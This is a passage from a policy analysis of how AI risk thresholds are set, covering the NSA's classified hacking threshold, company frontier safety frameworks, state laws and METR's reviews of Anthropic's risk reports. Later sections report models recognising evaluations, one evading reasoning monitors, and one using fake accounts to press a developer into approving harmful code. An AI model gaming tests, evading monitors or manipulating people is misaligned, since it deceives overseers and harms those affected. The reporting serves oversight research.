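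Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice. Part of the difficulty is that risk also depends on the chance that someone will attempt an attack, obtain the materials and avoid getting caught, which a success rate among volunteers doesn't include.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to connect uplift measured in a trial to the likelihood of an outbreak. It surveyed specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their view that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold increase in success, this would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. For example, a likelihood of 0.5% a year (an invented figure) would become 1%. A developer that had decided how much added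 risk it could tolerate could use such a forecast to derive a limit on uplift.

That calculation would be unreliable. The forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Outbreaks are presumably even harder to predict, and predictions about them are much harder to check. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, but that agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

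A developer still has to choose a limit, because the limit determines how large the study must be. If the baseline success rate is 6.6%, a fivefold increase would raise it to 33%, and a trial with about 30 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting that. Detecting an increase of 5 percentage points would require hundreds of people per group. METR advises companies to think in advance about which results would trigger stronger safeguards, and to build those safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The filters that companies now use against biological and chemical misuse probably took months to develop.

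## The classified threshold for hacking capability

NIST and the Berkeley group leave developers to choose their own limits, but the US government is setting one itself for hacking. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, security agencies set a classified capability threshold for how good at hacking a frontier model has to be before they ask to examine it ahead of release.

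### From the benchmark to early access

The order gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1. The Treasury shares the work with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian ones. The process has five steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
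2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that description.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Defense Department.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
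5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. One aim is to let them strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, before attackers get the model.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. A developer that planned to release its model to power companies on October 1 and to everyone else on November 1 could give the government access from September 1.

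The order is unclear about how much the NSA's director decides. It assigns the director "such a determination" just after mentioning both the threshold and the designation of models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets this to mean that the director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

Developers don't have to take part, and the order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers still can't opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. In practice, though, the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without its developer's help, so a company that refused would mostly delay the test until the model's public release. According to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the NSA's deputy director said in August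 that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but didn't say which companies were participating.

Crossing the threshold leads to an examination, but the order doesn't specify what should happen next. It doesn't specify which safeguards a covered model needs or which test result should stop its release. The threshold is therefore weaker than the capability thresholds GovAI's researchers had in mind, which would trigger safeguards or a halt.

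The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the process could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risk. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

### What NIST's centre does

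NIST has a small role. Its director is one of several officials whom the lead agencies consult on the benchmark and the framework, so NIST can advise on how to run the test. But the order doesn't name NIST among those the NSA's director consults about the determination, so it has no formal say in the limit.

The order doesn't mention NIST's testing centre, which has its own voluntary agreements with developers. The centre extended these to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. In June, the administration told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre published its assessment of the Chinese model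 GLM-5.2 in July, so the pause was either short or didn't cover every model.

Officials also disagreed about who should do the testing, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Some favoured the NSA, while others argued that only NIST's centre had the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. The centre had about 30 employees. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre has continued to test frontier models, but that nobody in the government or the companies is legally obliged to act on its findings.

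### The unpublished framework

The White House confirmed on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which covers matters such as confidentiality and access. An official told Axios that the White House had no obligation to broadcast something just because it was unclassified. CBS News (2026) reported on September 10 that the White House still hadn't released the framework, and it doesn't seem to have done so by early December.

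Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four federal bodies on September 1, seeking the text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the process, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Two sets of records followed:

- **September.** The government produced 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two White House officials who had taken part in the discussions.
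- **October 30.** The government withheld all 30 remaining records, 60 pages in total, but supplied an index describing them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), one is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

The second response came after the two sides agreed in September to narrow the request, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

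According to the index, the government is withholding the seven-page document under exemptions for classified information, information that another law protects, and privileged internal discussions. The first exemption seems to conflict with the official's remark in August, unless the government has since classified the document or only part of it is classified. The third may not apply if the document is a final decision. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued that final decisions of this kind are public records.

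#### Accounts from unnamed sources

Everything else about the contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. White House staff showed the framework to companies on August 4. Sources briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. They said the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several administration offices would take part in the review. Companies were to submit models close to release, and the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them.

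"Employees" would also have limited access during the review. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the limit would restrict a company's internal use of a powerful model, which ordinary release rules don't cover. But the word could also mean government employees, since the order calls for protections against insiders.

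According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), attendees weren't allowed to photograph or scan the final text, so companies have been working partly from memory. One source summed up the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean".

#### What these accounts suggest

The order bases the designation on cyber capability, whether or not a developer publishes the model's weights. The framework's definition reportedly leaves out open models, although anyone can download one and remove its refusals. Officials told companies that they might include open models later, but even then a voluntary process in Washington would probably do little about Chinese developers.

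Requiring a model to be "state-of-the-art" would also make the threshold depend on how capable other models are. A model that led the field in August could fall outside the definition by December without becoming any worse at hacking. A fixed score on a hacking test would avoid this problem, though it might eventually cover nearly every new model.

The government may not have a numerical threshold. The White House's August statement was about the framework and didn't mention the benchmark. The agencies may have finished the benchmark on time and kept the number from companies, or they may rely mostly on judgment. The "you know what I mean" remark fits either explanation.

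### How voluntary the process is

*White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before the models returned. Because of this precedent, a developer may not feel free to refuse the government's request for a 30-day review.

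On December 6, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He didn't name the models or say whether any had crossed the classified threshold. If his account is right, the government has sometimes made the decision that NIST leaves to the developer's management, but outsiders can't tell which test result, if any, led to it.

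VandeHei also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and NIST's centre about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies apparently volunteered this information. The administration asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. A benchmark for finding software flaws might not have detected this progress, because breaking the mathematics behind encryption is a different skill.

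### The case for a secret test

The administration has given few reasons for its secrecy. Mitchell reports two, national security and the fact that the framework is still evolving. The evolving framework isn't a convincing reason, since NIST regularly publishes drafts and revises them. National security is a stronger one, at least for the benchmark.

Developers can game published tasks, and they are tempted to aim for a low score when a high one brings extra scrutiny. Keeping the tasks hidden makes them harder to game.

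The tasks could be dangerous because a realistic hacking test might include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or reveal which kinds of system the NSA considers easiest to break into. Publishing the results is also risky. If a foreign government learned that one company's unreleased model was far ahead of the others, it would know which company's weights to target for theft.

One argument for hiding the threshold is that if developers knew the limit was 40 tasks out of 100, some might aim for 39. This matters less than it seems, because a developer that made its model truly worse at hacking to stay below 40 would have done what the government presumably wanted. The danger is that the developer would hide the ability instead, and hidden tasks and good elicitation protect against that better than a hidden threshold does.

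### The case against

Outsiders can't check whether a secret test measures what it should. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* quotes the institute's Aya Ibrahim as saying that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks". If the NSA allowed only one attempt at each task, for example, it could pass a model whose results on a more realistic test would worry the agency. The agency's experts may well have thought of this, but nobody outside can confirm that they have.

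Developers also can't plan for a threshold they don't know. A company that expected its next model to cross it could set aside 30 days, prepare a secure place for the review and start work on safeguards early. Under the order, developers can ask the government, but this is easier for a company with staff in Washington and regular contact with the NSA than for a small one that wasn't invited to the August meeting. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes this argument on behalf of developers who weren't included. Smaller companies also told Nolan that customers might prefer models that seemed "government-approved".

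Finally, an agency can change a secret limit without outsiders noticing. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to set limits in advance so that they couldn't change them after a bad result. Similarly, the government could raise a secret limit for a company it likes or lower it for one it doesn't. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Protect Democracy's lead counsel told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", and for mistakes that openness could prevent.

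Much of the disagreement comes from treating the process as a single secret. The table separates its parts.

| Part | What publishing it could give away | What outsiders could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks | Material to train on, and perhaps real security flaws | Check whether the tasks resemble real attacks |
| Test method, such as attempts, tools and budget | Little, unless the tools are secret | Judge whether the test brings out a model's full ability |
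| Threshold | A number that developers could aim to stay under | Plan ahead, and notice if the limit moves |
| Results for each model | Which model attackers should use or steal | Compare them with the developer's own tests |
| Review procedure | Almost nothing | Find out whom to contact, who sees the model and how to object |

There is a strong case for keeping the tasks and some results secret, but a weak one for the rest. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who drew a similar distinction to Mitchell's, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but said, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." NIST's hidden-data programme keeps only the data secret, which shows that partial secrecy is possible.

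For hacking, the government could keep 100 test tasks secret and publish 100 practice tasks of similar difficulty, along with the method and a limit of 40 solved tasks. A developer whose model solved 15 of the practice tasks could be fairly confident that it was below the limit, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 23%. A developer whose model solved 38 would know to leave time for a review. Researchers could check the practice tasks for errors, and the secret ones would still be hard to train for. The agencies would have to replace both sets as models improved and check that they were still similarly difficult.

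### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the benchmark should stay classified. In an October 2026 proposal by Mingyan Liu, it objects that the NSA both writes the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake.

Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These nonprofits, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term research for the government. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they have no financial stake in whether a model gets the designation. The government would still make the final decision.

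This would bring a second group of experts to the test without revealing it to the public. They could notice, for example, that the NSA had allowed too few attempts or that its tasks were too easy. But the centres would be more independent of the developers than of the government, since the ones Liu names are sponsored by the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor might hesitate to tell an important client that its test was poor. Publishing a short statement from the assessors on whether the test was sound, without the tasks, would help. The extra step could also use up some of the 30 days, though Liu considers the added time and cost manageable.

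The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud computing services. Independent assessors examine each service, and federal officials then decide whether to authorize it. The comparison is imperfect because FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so cloud companies can prepare for them. AI developers would still not know the limit.

Second, Liu recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. A rural hospital or a small power company can't now tell whether it qualifies for early access or what it would have to change to qualify. Published criteria would fix that and give NIST a clearer role. They wouldn't reveal the hacking threshold, so developers would still have to ask whether a model was covered.

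### Whether a secret threshold answers the critics

Critics of the AI RMF complained that it sets no threshold. The order partly addresses this complaint by transferring the choice of one limit from companies that profit from releasing models to security agencies that know more about attackers.

However, the NSA has an interest in the capability it is measuring, because it breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. The Congressional Research Service notes that a presidential memorandum issued three days after the order tells national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. This doesn't show that the NSA will be lenient, but it is a good reason to have someone else check its work.

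The threshold also differs from the risk tolerance in Measure 2.6, which applies to the risk left after safeguards. The NSA's designation depends only on how well a model can hack, so a covered model with excellent safeguards might pose much less risk than a slightly weaker one with poor safeguards. A developer that learned its model wasn't covered could record that fact, but it wouldn't have estimated the probability or severity of an attack.

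Even as a capability threshold, the classified limit can't support a public argument that a model is safe. A power company deciding whether to use the model would have to trust the assessment without seeing the test, the result or the limit. The order covers only cyber capability, so the company still has to choose its own limits for biological weapons and for models that undermine their developers' tests.

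On balance, the order answers the objection about who should set the limit better than the objection that the limit is missing. Publishing the threshold and the test method would partly answer the second objection with little risk to security. The government would also have to state what a developer must do once its model exceeds the limit, because the order currently provides only for access and early sharing.

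## Developers' own thresholds and outside review

The government's classified limit covers only hacking. Developers set most of the thresholds in use for other dangers, such as biological weapons or models that sabotage their developers' work, and publish them in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have one. A company typically names abilities that would make a model seriously dangerous and describes what it will do when a model has them.

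### One threshold at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for models that could help people without specialist training make a biological or chemical weapon.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold at a model's ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

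OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High for this risk if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company says it identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each level at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. A model reaches the first level for these weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources help that would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1, from April 2026, is still built around such levels, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

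| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background | Novices with a basic technical background | People with low to medium resources |
| How much help | "Significant" | "Meaningful", compared with 2021 tools | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Evidence | No tests fixed in advance; a strong argument for safety | Test results and expert judgment | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment |
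| What follows | Filters, access controls, red-teaming and security measures | No deployment until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risk | Mitigations and a recommended level of security |

None of the three companies attaches a number to its threshold. The Active Site trial, whose participants were mostly undergraduates, couldn't exclude an uplift of 7 percentage points, and it is unclear from Anthropic's wording whether an uplift of that size would be "significant". Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which combines probability and severity, but it leaves "severe" to judgment.

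OpenAI's fixed baseline captures increases in risk that build up over successive models, which NIST's misuse guidance can miss. In the earlier ransomware example, ten successive models each cut the time per attack by 5%, which together led to 67% more attacks. A developer that compared the tenth model with the tools of 2021 would have to count that whole increase, not just the part added by the tenth model. Anthropic's separate threshold for novel weapons similarly uses a fixed baseline, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

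How a developer should respond when a model reaches a threshold is also open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the planned safeguards against misuse "fine directions" but says it is very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. Google DeepMind (2025) says it makes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which Measure 2.6 needs, but the company makes them itself. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, while at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, make the final decisions.

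### Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

Anthropic's most precise threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its usual rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. Anthropic illustrates the second condition with a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold, for a combined factor of 9. Doubling the rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

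Someone still has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and how much of any increase came from extra staff or computing power. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

In its first review of Anthropic's reasoning, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy to be informative, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the next report. In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's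 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed in November that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's own judgment about whether a model crosses the research threshold also affects how much outside scrutiny it has to accept. Under its policy, the company must get an external review if a model crosses that threshold and the public risk report leaves out important information, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's investors, asks for one. Otherwise, the company is working towards external review but is not required to get it.

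In 2026, OpenAI announced that, after reviewing test results and consulting experts, it could not rule out that a new model had Critical hacking capabilities. Its framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even if the company never plans to release it. If OpenAI treats "cannot rule out" as enough to trigger those safeguards, the company bears the burden of proof, as it would under a rule that the whole confidence interval must lie below a limit.

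### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Its current policy separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

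Anthropic argues that society cares about the total risk from all developers. If a careful company pauses and the others don't, it says, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore promises to delay only under certain conditions, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained, though it says it remains free to pause in other cases.

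The argument has some force, but any frontier developer could make it, and if they all did, none would stop. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by requiring both its board and the trust to approve the risk report when a decision to proceed relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who says Anthropic's new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. The company has used that flexibility, issuing five versions of the policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The May version revised the threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". Because Anthropic publishes the changes, outsiders can see when a threshold moves, but they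 may find it hard to tell whether the new one is more accurate or just easier to stay under.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for the California and New York laws, so those laws partly require what companies were already doing.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify a potentially catastrophic model, how they apply safeguards, and how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices.

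A developer in California therefore has to choose and state its own thresholds. It also has to explain how it uses national standards, though it doesn't have to adopt any particular one. If it cites the AI RMF, it still sets its own risk tolerance, as NIST asks organizations to do in Map 1.5.

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition provides the severity part of a risk threshold, but the state sets no maximum probability. The two companies in the first example, with yearly tolerances of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, could therefore both comply.

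The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced that ban with a requirement to publish frameworks, which brought the act close to California's approach. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, versus 15 days in California, and can be liable for up to $1 million for a first violation.

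Illinois has a similar law that also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to do so. An audit could catch a company that ignores its own framework, but it would do less about a framework with lax limits unless auditors can also question those limits.

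Making a framework legally binding also gives a company a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework and uses "catastrophic" in its main policy for even worse events, such as existential threats. Calvin calls the compliance document weaker than the main policy and says it contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. Amodei again cited flexibility. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with its own risk tiers and a step for deciding whether to accept a risk.

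Keeping separate documents is defensible, because a company would probably stop publishing ambitious goals if it could be fined for missing them. But readers can't assume that a state can enforce a strict promise in a company's best-known policy. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by specifying more of what the binding document must contain, including a minimum standard for its thresholds.

### METR's review of the misalignment claim

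Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, the longest argument concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which they would need to do serious harm unnoticed.
2. The expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about is low.
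3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low.
5. Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the known or situation-dependent kinds.

The safeguards are a weaker defence if the third claim is wrong. Anthropic rates a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The third claim is therefore important, and it is based partly on tests of how the models behave.

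Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from "very low" in its previous report. No published limit determined whether that increase was acceptable. The company's policy is to estimate the risk left after safeguards, the same quantity as in Measure 2.6, and then explain whether the benefits justify it. This is a reasonable approach, but it can allow more risk for a more useful model.

On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from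 the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light and was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

A reviewer can agree with a company's best guess about risk without finding that the company has demonstrated safety. For example, a reviewer might think the yearly chance of catastrophe is probably 1 in 10,000 but be unable to rule out 1 in 100. If the company's tolerance is 1 in 1,000, the best guess is within it, but the risk could still be ten times too high. Measure 2.6 calls for the organization to *demonstrate* that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, and by METR's account, Anthropic's report provided well short of the confidence that "demonstrate" suggests.

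Anthropic could answer that NIST never says how much confidence a demonstration needs, and that nobody yet knows how to rule out misalignment in a frontier model. Both points are fair, but they only explain why the evidence is weak.

METR's reason for agreeing, the models' limited capability, is also temporary. It is a good argument for July's models, but it weakens with each more capable model, and the case must then depend on the alignment tests and monitoring that METR found inadequate. METR's doubt about detecting a higher risk is relevant to Measure 2.13, under which an organization evaluates its own tests. If the methods would have produced a rating of "low" even for a considerably more dangerous model, the rating is weak evidence that this one is safe.

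### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR (2026) had raised such awareness in March as a possible weakness in Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6.

OpenAI reported a similar problem in November. According to its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the model showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. This may be because they are better behaved or because they recognized more of the simulations.

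Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a dangerous tendency. The test reveals such a tendency 90% of the time, and a safe model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1%.

Now suppose a dangerous model recognizes the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. The test catches it only 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, and the chance after a pass is

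(0.1 × 0.82) ÷ (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9) ≈ 8%.

The evaluator has learned very little from the pass. If the model's recognition of each test were independent of the others, running more would help, and ten tests would catch a dangerous model about 86% of the time. But if the model can recognize all the tests by a shared feature, such as an implausibly tidy office with one tempting secret file, the evaluator learns little more from ten passes than from one.

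A safe model might also recognize a test, and doing so isn't itself misbehaviour, so OpenAI's finding doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is dangerous. The finding does make good results weaker evidence of safety. Bad results are still mostly as informative as before, because a model that misbehaves during a test has shown that it can.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve harmful code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement came from training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. To help settle the question, evaluators can make tests more realistic and compare the results with records of ordinary use, but outsiders rarely have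 access to those records.

### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies have started to give outsiders that sort of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside banks.

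OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), it named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

More access can produce better-informed conclusions that outsiders are less able to check. METR's evaluators saw extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, and METR was free to share its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. But readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The lighter October review had no redactions.

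Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

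His point about authority is the strongest. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish a criticism and hope someone acts on it. The charge about independence is harder to assess. METR has publicly told Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate, which a captured reviewer would be less likely to do, but social ties could still affect how it judges close cases. Anthropic's rules for formal external reviews exclude people with a financial interest in the company or with family, romantic or household ties to its staff, but not friends.

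### The White House Accord

The federal government has encouraged outside checks through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

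The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors might apply. Before then, an auditor can still do useful work, such as checking whether a company ran the tests it promised. But internal controls concern whether a company's procedures are reliable, and reliable procedures can still enforce a limit that is far too high. To prevent that, the standards would have to address the limits themselves.

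### Who should set the limit

Developers have advantages in setting thresholds because they see their models first and can respond to a new danger in weeks. Anthropic had a threshold for automated AI research long before any of the three state laws took effect. If a legislature had fixed a list of tests in 2023, it would now be requiring tests that every frontier model passes.

The company that profits from a release also decides what "significant" means, whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. When METR and Anthropic disagreed about an early warning threshold, for example, Anthropic made the final decision. Nothing in the published frameworks suggests that these judgments are dishonest.

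A government limit would also address Anthropic's stated reason for not committing alone. A careful company that observed the limit wouldn't lose ground to competitors bound by the same law. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate.

The case for having government set the limit is weaker if the limit is secret, as it is for hacking, or if the agency lacks the staff to understand the evidence. An agency can also be too close to the industry or slow to correct a mistake, and a badly chosen limit would then bind everyone.

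The two kinds of limit could work together. A legislature could set the highest tolerable probability for the harms California has already defined. Developers could then work out which capabilities would bring a model near that limit and update the list as the technology changes. Assessors with inside access would check the developers' reasoning, and a regulator could reject it.

The regulator would still face cases like Anthropic's August report, where an informed reviewer thinks the risk is low but the evidence can't exclude a much higher risk. It could let such a model stay in use under close monitoring while its capabilities are limited, and require stronger evidence before the company trains or deploys a more capable one. Developers would need to know that rule before they started training, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has a strong reason to find the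 evidence sufficient.
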